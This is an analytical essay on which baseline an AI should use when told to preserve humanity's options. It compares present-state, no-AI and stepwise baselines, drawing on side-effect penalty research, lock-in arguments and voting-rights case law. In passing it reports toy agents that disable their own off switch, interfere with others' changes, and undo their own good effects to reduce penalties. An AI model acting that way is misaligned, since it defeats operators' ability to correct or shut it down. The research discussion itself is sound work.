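# Choosing a baseline when an AI is told to preserve humanity's options

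## Why preserving options requires a baseline

Option preservation means keeping many different futures available to humanity while people work out which of them they want. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence propose it as a goal for society during a period of very fast change. AI systems could also be given the instruction not to take away humanity's choices, whatever else they do. To follow that instruction, an AI has to recognize when an option has been lost, which it can only do by comparing the world with a reference world, such as the world of last year or the world as it would have turned out had nobody built the AI. This reference world is the baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect whether the AI defends a state of affairs or lets it go.

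For a civilization, an option is a future condition of society that people could still bring about if they chose to. Dividing the solar system's resources by treaty is an option today, but it would stop being one if a single company claimed the asteroids and could keep them. New options can also appear. By the 1970s, people could choose to rid the world of smallpox, which was not possible in 1700.

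### What "could still bring about" has to mean

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines a closely related idea, humanity's "potential", which much of the literature on existential risk uses to define the worst outcomes. In *The precipice*, for instance, Ord (2020) equates the loss of potential with lock-in to a bad set of futures. Greaves first considers interpreting potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. A future that was impossible last year cannot be possible now, so under this interpretation potential can only stay the same or fall.

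Greaves raises two problems with defining humanity's potential by which futures remain possible. First, almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could recreate humanity, so potential might never fall. Second, suppose people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing a global dictatorship. Every good future that could follow the regime is still possible, but humanity's prospects are clearly far worse. Greaves concludes that the definition has to include probabilities, and that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

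An AI told to preserve options cannot use that answer as it stands. Computing expected value requires a view about which futures are good, and much of the appeal of preserving options is that it seems to require no such view. The point about probability still applies, because an option is open only if a serious attempt to bring it about would have a good chance of success. A 1% chance is not enough, but how high the chance must be is a matter of judgment. Greaves accepts similar looseness in her own definitions, where a catastrophe destroys "a large fraction" of expected value. She suggests 90% and would also accept 50%.

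The words "if they chose to" also create a problem. Greaves considers defining potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course, but rejects this because what makes a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe is that people will not follow that course. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes a similar point against the idea that humanity's survival keeps a way out available, since later generations could decide to stop existing if the future went badly. The essay argues that people in the worst worlds would probably lack the ability or the motivation to reflect and coordinate on such a decision.

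The definition can address part of this objection. If "people could" includes being able to reach a decision together, then a population that cannot organize under total surveillance has lost options, even if it still has the physical means of change. Motivation is harder to address. Whatever the baseline, an AI could leave every option in place and people could still take none of the good ones.

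### Who proposes the aim, and what they leave out

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very capable AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for keeping options open. A viatopia is a society that has not reached the best future, and may not know what it would be, but is well placed to get close to it. MacAskill thinks aiming at a fixed end-state is a mistake, because each generation has been confident about what a perfect society looks like and its descendants have found the picture wrong, often repellent. He also rejects solving the most urgent problem of the day and then the next one, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, with no way to rank them. He argues that people can often identify a good intermediate state without knowing the final goal, just as a teenager with no career in mind knows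 that an education keeps possibilities open.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes preserving optionality, "so a wide variety of futures remain possible." This wording combines two standards. "Remain" implies a comparison with an earlier time, which suggests keeping the futures that are open now. "A wide variety" sets a level, which a society could meet even if none of today's possible futures were still open. He also lists enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian institutions, which means closing some futures. Among the goods he thinks any society would want are material abundance and technological capability, and both would open futures that nobody can reach today. The essay does not name a reference world that would settle how these goals fit together.

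MacAskill's earlier essay for Forethought, *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), is more concrete. Its section on keeping options open proposes delaying events that could force civilization onto one trajectory, but its measures seem to assume different baselines. MacAskill would delay large-scale extraction and settlement in space, and would have new treaties require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. The baseline here appears to be the present, in which no one owns those resources. He would also slow the intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of progress in which AI speeds up its own development. That proposal compares the world with the faster course it would otherwise have taken. Finally, he would have major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorize them, perhaps after 20 years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution naturally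 lapses after 19. An expiry date lets whoever is alive at the time decide again, without protecting any particular state of affairs.

The remaining item, preventing autocracy, has the most awkward ambiguity. Later in the essay, MacAskill says that the world's present level of democracy is fairly contingent, and probably higher than a rerun of history would produce. If he is right, an AI that measures losses against today's world has to defend a level of democracy that came about partly by luck. If it measures them against a typical course of history instead, a good deal of democracy could disappear without counting as a loss.

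Shorter statements of the aim have the same gap. *Claude’s constitution*, Anthropic's document about its Claude models, states that humanity need not get everything about the transition right but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes." Recovering means getting back to something, and the sentence doesn't specify what. People can fill in that baseline case by case and argue about it when they disagree. But an AI that has to apply the sentence to thousands of decisions a day will use some baseline, even if nobody chose one.

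### The baseline and the measure

The most exact treatment of the problem comes from a narrower field, the study of side effects in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by collecting numerical reward. An agent with the task of crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase if nothing in its reward mentions vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for disturbing the world:

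total reward = task reward − β × d(current world; baseline world)

The function d measures how far the current world deviates from the baseline world, and β sets how much weight that deviation gets relative to the task. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, which takes only a little longer, but still breaks eggs when asked to make an omelette, because there is no other way to make one.

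The formula separates two choices that the phrase "preserve options" runs together. One is the baseline. The other is the measure of deviation from it. Three baselines matter most:

- The present-state baseline is the world as it is on the day operators switch the AI on. The technical papers call it the starting state.
- The no-AI baseline is the world as it would have developed had the AI never acted, which the papers call inaction.
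- The moving baseline is a reference that the AI recomputes at each step from the current world, asking what would follow if it did nothing now. The papers' name for it is stepwise inaction.

Measures differ in whether they count gained options. Let B be the set of options open in the baseline world and W the set open in the actual world. A loss-only measure counts only the options in B that are absent from W. A two-way measure also counts the options in W that are absent from B. If B contains a, b and c, and W contains b, c, d and e, the loss-only measure gives 1 and the two-way measure gives 3.

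A third possibility, comparing only the totals, is a bad one. In the small case above, the total rises from three to four, which hides the loss of option a. Krakovna and colleagues make this criticism of measures based only on how much an agent can reach. If one reachable state replaces another, the total may not change, and the agent is not penalized for what it destroyed. The measures they prefer, relative reachability and attainable utility, avoid this by comparing the two worlds item by item. They also allow for degrees, whereas the count above treats each option as either open or closed.

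Their experiments with agents in small grid worlds show that the choice of baseline and the choice of measure are separate. In one world, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route leaves it recoverable. One measure was based only on how hard it was to return to the exact baseline world. Moving the box in either direction made that impossible, so both routes received the maximum penalty and the agent took the short one under all three baselines. Switching to either of the item-by-item measures fixed this behavior under every baseline. Other faults appeared under some baselines but not others.

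Whether gains should count is disputed. Two-way measures penalize improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this can hinder an agent from making changes people would welcome. Loss-only measures have a less obvious drawback, which appeared in another grid world where the agent could disable its own off switch and so keep running until it reached its goal. With the no-AI baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the two-way versions. The likely reason is that an agent that stays on can reach more than one that operators have shut down, and a loss-only measure doesn't count increases. For the same reason, it would not penalize an AI that gained power without visibly taking anything from anyone.

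These results need care when applied to humanity's options. The worlds have only a handful of squares, and the paper presents them as a proof of concept. Reachability in them also means what the agent itself could reach, whereas an option here is something that people could bring about. The two can differ greatly, since an AI might be able to restore a lost way of life that no human community could restore without it. The structure of the problem still transfers, because preserving humanity's options also requires choosing both a baseline and a measure.

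### Entrenchment and drift

A poorly chosen baseline can lead to two opposite errors. One is entrenchment, which means keeping present arrangements in place when people want to change them. An AI would make this error if it blocked a new constitution because adopting it would end the option of living under the old one, or if it protected a voting system just because that system was in force when the AI was switched on. MacAskill's 2025 essay gives a reason to take the voting example seriously. Most democracies use plurality voting, which he thinks represents the public's will very poorly, and reform is rare because any change to the rules shifts the balance of power. An AI that protected the existing rules would make reform even harder.

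Drift is the error of letting options disappear because no single comparison shows the loss. Suppose an AI takes over running a food supply one task at a time. Each handover is small, people could reverse it within weeks, and a check that day finds nothing wrong. Thirty years later, nobody is left who could run the system without the AI, because that option disappeared gradually rather than on any one day.

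### A running example

Suppose options 1 to 10 are open on the day operators switch the AI on.

Over fifty years without the AI, a vote closes options 1 and 2, a drought closes option 3, and a new option, 11, opens. Eight options are left.

With the AI, the same vote takes place and closes options 1 and 2. The AI prevents the drought, so option 3 survives. Its reorganization of the economy closes options 4 and 5. Options 11 to 14 open, bringing the total to ten.

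| World | Options open | Number open |
|---|---|---|
| At switch-on | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 |
| After 50 years without the AI | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 8 |
| After 50 years with the AI | 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10 |

The vote might be a decision to flood a populated valley, the drought might end farming across a region, and the reorganization might dissolve the trades on which two older ways of life depended. The example simplifies a good deal. It treats each option as either open or closed, ignoring cases where an option has, say, a 1% chance of being reachable. It also counts all options equally, though Krakovna and colleagues point out that people care far more about some states than others and suggest adding weights. Finally, the vote comes out the same in both worlds, which assumes that fifty years alongside a powerful AI didn't change the voters' decision.

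Even so, the table does not show how much humanity has lost in the world with the AI. That world has as many open options as there were at switch-on, and two more than the world without the AI, but they are not the same options. People closed options 1 and 2 themselves, and the AI closed 4 and 5. Option 3 is open only because the AI intervened, and options 12 to 14 exist only in the world the AI reorganized. To measure the loss, someone has to choose a reference, which could be a row of the table or one it does not contain, and decide whether the new options count.

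## The present state of the world as the baseline

With the present-state baseline, someone records which options are open when the AI is switched on, and the AI compares every later world with that record. If a recorded option is no longer open, it counts as lost, no matter who or what closed it.

In the running example, the record holds options 1 to 10. After fifty years with the AI, options 1, 2, 4 and 5 are missing, so the loss-only measure gives 4. The two-way measure also counts options 11 to 14, which nobody had at switch-on, and gives 8. People closed two of the four missing options themselves, by voting.

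The AI can lower these numbers by acting differently. Suppose, for simplicity, that stopping the vote affects only options 1 and 2.

| What the AI does over fifty years | Recorded options lost | Loss-only measure | Two-way measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prevents the drought and reorganizes the economy | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Does both and also stops the vote | 4, 5 | 2 | 6 |
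| Prevents the drought and stops the vote, but leaves the economy alone | none | 0 | 1 |

Stopping the vote cuts the loss from 4 to 2. If the AI also gives up the reorganization, the loss-only measure falls to zero. The two-way measure still counts option 11, which would have opened anyway, so the AI also has a reason to keep that option from opening.

### How interference arises

Stopping the vote would be interference, the term Krakovna and colleagues use when an agent blocks changes that come from other agents or from nature. The AI needs no opinion about democracy, or about flooding valleys, to arrive at it:

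1. The record lists options 1 and 2 but not who is entitled to close them.
2. The AI predicts that the vote will close both.
3. Its penalty is β times the deviation from the record, so letting the vote go ahead adds 2β to the penalty.
4. Stopping the vote avoids that penalty. Unless doing so costs more than 2β in task reward, the plan without a vote scores higher.

Raising β doesn't help. A larger β makes the AI more careful about its own side effects, but it also gives the AI a stronger reason to control what everyone else does.

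Small simulated agents already behave this way. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which a toy train ran around a track and one agent was penalized for any departure from the initial state. The agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. Krakovna and colleagues also found interference, in an agent that took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. They note that the baseline works well where the agent is the only source of change. That might be true of a robot alone in a warehouse at night, but it is never true of an agent in a society. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) drop the baseline after a short discussion because the stagnation it implies seems undesirable.

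A defender could reply that deciding such questions by vote is itself an option on the record (option 6), so stopping the vote would add to the loss. But stopping the vote now would close option 6 and save options 1 and 2, so the loss would still fall, from 4 to 3 instead of 2. Giving option 6 more weight would remove the incentive to ban the vote, but the AI might still prevent the change by allowing the vote and persuading people to reject the proposal, which would leave option 6 open.

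A powerful AI could keep preserving today's options for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible for a dominant institution to pursue fixed values for at least millions of years. In the most extreme version it describes, the institution halts technological and social progress to avoid ever facing situations that its original values can't be used to judge. The paper argues that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and adds that some kinds of stability may be crucial if people want liberal democracy to survive. But a list of options recorded on one day could end up serving as those fixed values, even if no one intended it.

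### The case for using the present

The great advantage of using the present as a baseline is that people can inspect it, record it and argue about the record, whereas a world without the AI has to be modelled. The advantage is smaller for options than for physical objects such as vases, because whether people *could* bring about some future condition is partly a matter of judgment. But that judgment is about the actual world, so outsiders can check it against evidence from the time.

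A comparison with a fixed record from the switch-on day would also reveal some forms of drift, such as the gradual loss of the food supply that daily checks miss. It protects only the options on that record. If option 12 opens in year 20 and disappears in year 40, a comparison that counts only losses since the switch-on day won't detect that it is gone.

Another argument for using the present as the baseline is that it contains evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues observe that by the time a robot arrives in a house, its residents have already arranged the place to suit themselves. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates the idea with an elaborate house of cards. Someone who has never seen one still knows not to knock it down, because someone must have built it, and nobody goes to that much trouble without caring about the result.

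Their algorithm turns this into a calculation. The robot considers different preferences a resident might have, written θ, and simulates how a person with each would have acted before the robot arrived. It then chooses the preferences under which the observed state s₀ is most probable:

θ* = the θ that maximizes p(s₀ | θ), where p(s₀ | θ) is the sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

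If the resident didn't care about a vase in the middle of the room, many of the simulated histories would end with it broken. An intact vase is therefore evidence that she cares about it. The robot can infer much less from a carpet, which looks the same whether or not she minds people walking on it.

The robot avoided the vase and the toy train without being told to. In another test, it saw two apples in a basket and harvested more. In a third, it put a battery into the train to keep it running, even though its stated task was only to reach a door. The agent penalized for every deviation harvested no apples and, when given the same door task, let the train stop.

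These results support learning from the present more than preserving it. The residents wanted to keep the train running, which meant using up a battery that was there when the robot arrived. An AI could infer this by treating the initial state as evidence of what the residents wanted, but if it used that state as a baseline, it would count the used battery as a loss.

The evidence also has gaps. When the robot knew where the resident had started, and her route never passed near a vase, it inferred nothing about vases and broke one. Shah and colleagues point out that the method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because humans did not put it there. They also report that the inferred preferences usually favor keeping things as they are, which can conflict with the task people have set.

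Later work extended the method and showed more of its limits. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, applied it to simulated robots, one of which learned to balance on its front leg from a single snapshot, though it sometimes fell over. They concede that a messy room reveals little about how clean its owner wants it if he has been too busy to tidy up. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements of household objects from 72 people and tested models that put new items away according to each person's habits. Models that used both earlier arrangements and the current one did better than models that used either alone. Homes are very different from societies, but if a snapshot is incomplete evidence of what people want in a home, it is probably worse evidence of what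 they want in a society.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a different reason to start from what exists. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it contains. They can also value it for its special relation to them, as someone might prefer the battered table their family has always eaten at to a better one. He also briefly considers the idea that people must accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to their wishes.

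If Cohen is right, it matters that options 4 and 5 were ways of life people had, and options 12 to 14 do not simply make up for them. That supports counting losses separately from gains. It does not support the whole record, because Cohen's bias covers only things that have value, and a list made at switch-on also includes plurality voting and every other arrangement people have put up with. Cohen also does not say how strong the bias should be, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes him declining to weigh it against other considerations. An AI cannot leave that open as a person can, because it needs a value for β.

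Critics explain Cohen's cases in other ways, which would lead to different baselines. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) observes that people who want to maximize value can explain many of the cases by saying that historical significance itself makes a thing valuable. The switch-on date would then have no special role, since an old cathedral would matter more than last year's tax code. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to conserve on people's attachments, which are painful to sever. On Quigley's view, a record made at switch-on would become a worse baseline over fifty years, because nobody alive would be attached to many of the things in it, and it would omit things people had since come to love.

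### Why that day?

The date of the snapshot determines which options the AI protects, but the people who set it will probably choose it for other reasons, such as a product launch. If operators had switched on the AI the day after the vote, the record would have held only options 3 to 10. The loss after fifty years would have been 2, and the AI would have had no reason to object to the vote. The moral standing of the voters' decision cannot depend on when the AI was switched on.

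An AI switched on in 1700 would have taken as its baseline a world in which states could maintain slavery with little organized opposition. Abolition made slavery much harder to maintain, so the AI would have counted abolition as a loss of options.

Arbitrary cutoffs are often useful, which is the best defence of this baseline. Tax years and voting ages have to start somewhere, and a fixed line prevents endless argument about where it should be. But a tax year that began a month later would collect much the same tax, whereas changing the date of the snapshot can reverse what the AI does. Announcing the date in advance would also give people a reason to rush through whatever changes they wanted the AI to protect. Operators could update the record every few years to make the first date matter less, but each update would make earlier losses part of the baseline, so a slow enough decline would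 go unnoticed.

### Existing arrangements as choices

In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against treating the present as a neutral starting point. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. Sunstein thinks the Court's choice of baseline was a deeper mistake than overriding an elected legislature, which is the usual criticism. The Court treated the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as natural, so it saw only changes to that distribution as taking sides. But the law of property and contract had helped to produce that distribution. When the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), it took the opposite view and described the absence of a minimum wage as a subsidy to employers who underpaid.

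Designers who use the present state of the world as an AI's baseline do so because they want the AI to stay neutral about which future is best. But the AI then counts departures from existing arrangements as losses and counts nothing against the arrangements themselves. Earlier laws and struggles produced those arrangements, and some people had no say in them, so defending them means siding with the people who won those struggles.

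The argument that the world reflects what people want is also weaker when many people shape the world. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the observed state as one person's work, when in reality many people act at once and constrain one another. A household robot can usually ignore this problem. But an AI that studied a segregated city and concluded that its residents wanted segregation would have mistaken what some residents wanted for what they all wanted.

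Sunstein's argument shows that using the present as a baseline needs a justification, but it doesn't rule one out. Any other baseline would also be a choice, and people have at least built their lives around existing arrangements. That justifies some caution about sudden change, but not an AI that prevents the people who live under those arrangements from changing them.

### The reversal test

People also tend to favor whatever they already have. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, participants received either a mug or a chocolate bar, regardless of which they preferred, and could then swap it for the other. About nine in ten kept the item they received, whichever it was.

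In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best available, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect the bias.

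An AI that combines the present-state baseline with a two-way measure fails this test by design. Suppose the voting age is 18. The AI penalizes both lowering it to 16 and raising it to 21, because either change moves the world away from the recorded state. If the voting age had been 25 when the AI was switched on, it would have penalized changes from 25 in the same way. It can't give an explanation because it never compared the alternatives.

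Bostrom and Ord also propose a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is going to make people less intelligent, and doctors give everyone a therapy that keeps intelligence at its present level. Later the chemical disappears, and because the therapy still works, people will become more intelligent than before. Few would want to undo the therapy to prevent this, which makes it hard to argue that the original level was worth preserving for its own sake. In the running example, the AI might prevent the drought by building reservoirs, and the rains might later return. Under a two-way measure, any new options the extra water opens would count against the AI, so it would have a reason to drain the reservoirs.

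Bostrom and Ord accept that the person challenged may have a good explanation. Change can be costly or risky, and a level that has evolved over a long time may suit its surroundings. An advocate of option preservation can add that people should be able to return to the present state even if it isn't the best one. That defense works well for a measure that counts only lost options, because lowering the voting age to 16 doesn't prevent anyone from raising it back to 18. It doesn't help in cases like the flooded valley, where the change people want is permanent.

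### An anthill that nobody may alter

All these objections assume that people know which changes they want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer looks at what happens when they cannot conceive of those changes. He imagines humans who serve ants faithfully, where the humans stand for superintelligent AI and the ants stand for us.

In his first scenario, the humans build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears. They do only tasks the ants can understand, and they never develop science. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, and colonies collapse.

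In a later scenario, the humans have laboratories on Mars and are spreading through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. They watch for new diseases, have begun to deal with meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and are working on moving the Earth to safety as the sun changes. But the anthill is sacred, so the humans may not alter it or move the ants into space. Conitzer grants that some people might find this acceptable, but suggests that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different anthills.

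The later scenario is close to what a very capable AI would do with a present-state baseline. The ants keep everything they had on the first day, but they never gain anything that would require changing the anthill, and they cannot know what they are missing. A loss-only measure would be less strict, since it would allow new options as long as the old ones stayed open. In the running example, though, options 12 to 14 opened because of a reorganization that closed 4 and 5, and much of what people have gained from science similarly displaced older ways of life.

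The analogy is limited because ants cannot learn what a planet is, while people can learn a good deal, perhaps with an AI's help. Conitzer's argument is about AI that exceeds humans as far as humans exceed ants, and he says that many alignment researchers may have more modest systems in mind. With those systems, people could probably see some of what they were losing under the baseline and ask to change it.

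### A legal test that used the status quo

American voting law relied on a similar baseline for decades. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and localities, most of them in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. They had to show that a change had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or limiting the right to vote because of race. Judging the effect required choosing something to compare the new rules with.

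In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court used the existing rules as the baseline for judging New Orleans's new city council districts. Black residents made up about 45% of the population, but under the old map no district had a clear majority of Black registered voters, and no Black candidate had won a seat. The new map created one such district out of five. The Court held that Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act prohibited "retrogression", meaning a change that left minority voters worse off than before. The new map passed because it improved on the old one, even though it still left Black voters with much less than a proportional share of the council. The Court also held that the city's two seats elected by all voters were not open to review, because they had existed since 1954.

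*Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board* (2000) took this further. About a fifth of the Louisiana parish's residents were Black, but none of its twelve school board districts had a Black majority. The board adopted a new map that also had none, although local civil rights advocates had shown that two were possible. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Section 5 did not block a map drawn with a discriminatory purpose unless the purpose was to make things worse. Justice Scalia's opinion explained that courts applying Section 5 compared a new map with the status quo, however discriminatory. He contrasted this with Section 2 of the act, under which plaintiffs could challenge the status quo itself, so courts had to compare it with a hypothetical alternative.

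The test stopped officials from taking away gains that minority voters had already made. It also protected later gains, because each approved change became the new point of comparison. A baseline fixed on the day an AI is switched on would not protect later gains. But the test protected very little where minority voters had little to begin with.

Congress partly reversed the *Bossier* decision in 2006 by amending Section 5 to cover any discriminatory purpose, but it kept the retrogression standard for effects. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, on the ground that it relied on voting data from the 1960s and 1970s and no longer reflected current conditions. The Court left Section 5 itself in place, but Congress has not enacted a new formula. The retrogression test therefore remains in the statute but has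 almost no practical effect, except where a court finds that a state or locality violated voting rights protected by the Constitution and orders it to seek approval.

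## The world without the AI as the baseline

A second baseline is what would have happened without the AI. If people would have voted to flood the valley anyway, then the AI did not cause the flooding and has no reason to stop the vote.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) worked this idea out in detail in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted a powerful AI to be able to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without transforming the world. As in the side-effects formula, their AI maximizes its success at the goal minus a weighted penalty, R, for its impact. They measured impact against a baseline world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They imagine that the signal that switches it on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. If X is the signal getting through and ¬X is the gas blocking it, the AI has low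 impact when its forecast of the world given X is close to its forecast given ¬X. The chance of blocking can be as small as the designers like, because a forecast that assumes an event does not depend on how likely the event was.

One version of R uses a very long list of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange:

R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|, where V is any combination of values those variables could take

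Nobody needs to care about these variables. If the list contains millions or billions of them, Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. For an AI told to preserve humanity's options, the list would contain options instead.

In the running example, options 4 to 11 are open after fifty years without the AI.

| What the AI does over fifty years | Baseline options lost | Loss-only measure | Two-way measure |
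|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents the drought and reorganizes the economy | 4, 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Does both and also stops the vote | 4, 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Reorganizes the economy but lets the drought happen | 4, 5 | 2 | 5 |

Stopping the vote no longer improves the AI's score. It leaves the loss-only measure at 2 and raises the two-way measure from 6 to 8, because options 1 and 2 would have closed without the AI. This baseline also protects option 11, which was missing from the switch-on record but would have opened without the AI, so keeping it closed now counts as a loss. Under the same baseline, an AI switched on in 1700 would have had no reason to defend slavery, provided that abolition would have come without the AI.

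This baseline also shows the gradual loss of human control over the food supply, since without the AI people would still be running it themselves after thirty years.

The drawback of this baseline is that it doesn't count losses that would have happened anyway. An AI that could easily have prevented the drought but did nothing gets a score of zero. Its designers can make drought prevention part of its task, but only if they think of it.

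### Offsetting

The last row of the table shows that, under the two-way measure, the AI can reduce its penalty from 6 to 5 by letting the drought close option 3. Closing options 12 to 14 as well would reduce it to 2. Suppose the AI's operators reward it for preventing the drought. It builds reservoirs, collects the reward and then drains the reservoirs, because a region that can still farm is a deviation from the world without the AI. This is called offsetting, in which an AI undoes its own good effects to return the world to the baseline.

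Krakovna and colleagues illustrate offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off before it falls from the end and breaks. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact. Once the agent has its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt.

A loss-only measure removes the incentive to bring the drought back, because the AI isn't penalized for keeping option 3 open. But it leaves an incentive to undo some other changes. Suppose the AI could reverse its reorganization of the economy. Doing so would reopen options 4 and 5 and close options 12 to 14. The measure would fall from 2 to 0, the best possible score, because options 12 to 14 were never open in the world without the AI, so closing them doesn't count as a loss. Yet people who had spent decades building their lives around those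 options would lose them.

Sometimes an AI should undo what it has done. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens the door of a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Comparing the outcome with the world in which the agent stayed at home gives it a reason to close the door. The researchers suggest using the task reward to distinguish this kind of undoing from the unwanted kind, such as putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. If the agent earns its reward for every moment the vase stays intact, and not just for lifting it off the belt, the agent no longer benefits from putting the vase back.

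### Rewarding only what would have stayed open

The same paper builds the no-AI baseline into a reward for keeping future tasks possible. It starts with an agent that does not know what people will ask of it next, and so earns extra reward for being able to complete many possible tasks. Leaving out a factor that spreads the reward over time, the extra reward is

β × the sum over tasks i of F(i) × γⁿ

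Here F(i) is the probability of task i, n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The agent gets less reward for a task that takes longer and none for an impossible one.

On its own, this reward leads to interference, because the agent gains by taking away a meal that someone is about to eat. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a task only when both agents could complete it. In a world without chance events, the reward changes from γⁿ to γ^max(n, n′), where n′ is the number of steps the reference agent would need, so its size depends on the slower agent.

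In the running example, the reference world has eight options, and six of them (6 to 11) are also open in the world with the AI. If each option counts as one task, the AI earns credit for six of the eight. The shortfall is 2, the same result as under the loss-only measure. Saving options 1 and 2 from the vote would earn no credit, because the reference agent couldn't use them.

A short proof shows that, under this method, an agent with no task of its own would have no incentive to interfere. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, and γ is below 1, γ^max(n, n′) can never exceed γ^n′, which is what an agent that does nothing receives for every task. So no course of action could bring the agent more reward than doing nothing. In the paper's small simulations, only the agent with the reference left a person's sushi alone.

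This makes precise what the no-AI baseline can achieve when the reference world is known. The proof covers only worlds without chance, and the paper leaves the choice of default behavior to others. The method also doesn't fully remove offsetting, because the agent can still gain by returning the vase to the belt, presumably because tasks that need a broken vase take longer to start when the vase is whole. *Be Considerate* (2021) compares the method with its own and notes that the reward still depends on what the agent could do later, not on what people could do.

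### Which AI is missing?

"The world without the AI" could mean a world without this one system, without any system like it, or without any AI.

Removing only this system may change very little. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the gas blocked the signal, the engineers would probably just try again, so even the baseline world would contain the AI a few minutes later. They suggest that designers could make the AI disregard later attempts. Rivals are harder to disregard. If a competitor would have launched a similar system within months and reorganized the economy in the same way, options 4 and 5 would have closed anyway, and the AI's loss would fall from 2 to 0. The competitor's system could make the same calculation, so both systems would have a loss of 0 even though the options were gone. Philosophers call this pattern preemption.

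A related danger is that many AIs, each with a small impact, could have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they say this patches one problem and does not prove that no others remain.

Removing every AI from the reference world would prevent one system's actions from excusing another's, but it would also make each system responsible for what all the others did. If another company's product closed option 7, this AI would count the loss as its own and have a reason to fight the product, even if people had freely chosen it. It is also unclear which systems to remove. Banks and search engines used machine learning long before people worried about humanity's options, and a world without any machine learning would differ from ours in ways unrelated to the system in question.

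A baseline world without any system like this one avoids the extremes, but someone has to decide which systems count as similar. The best baseline probably depends on who is using it. A regulator who wants to know how an industry has affected people's options should remove the whole industry from the baseline. An AI deciding how to act needs a comparison it can affect, so removing only itself is the more natural choice, despite the problem with rivals.

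### The nearest world without it

Even once we have settled which AI is missing, we still have to specify what the rest of the world would be like. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard philosophical account of such counterfactuals in the 1960s and 1970s. On this account, "If the AI had stayed off, the trades would have survived" is true if the trades survive in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the AI stayed off. Usually, the most similar worlds are those that match our history exactly until shortly before the AI was switched on, then diverge through a small change.

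The blocked signal is a good candidate for that small change. Without something like it, asking what the world is like given that the AI is off can produce a misleading answer. If a company has spent billions on an AI and never switched it on, the most likely explanation may be a war or a financial crash, which would itself close many options. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the difference between assuming an event and asking what it would have caused, and they use the first because it is simpler. The wire makes this fairly safe, because a random fluctuation in a gas is little evidence about wars or markets.

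Nearness determines where the no-AI world begins, but people still have to work out how it continues. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because the breakfast included apricots. The election is so close that this one vote makes Alice the winner. Over fifty years, small differences like this would change who governed, what people invented and who was born. The running example therefore simplifies when it gives a single list of options, 4 to 11, because a forecaster could honestly give only a probability for each option.

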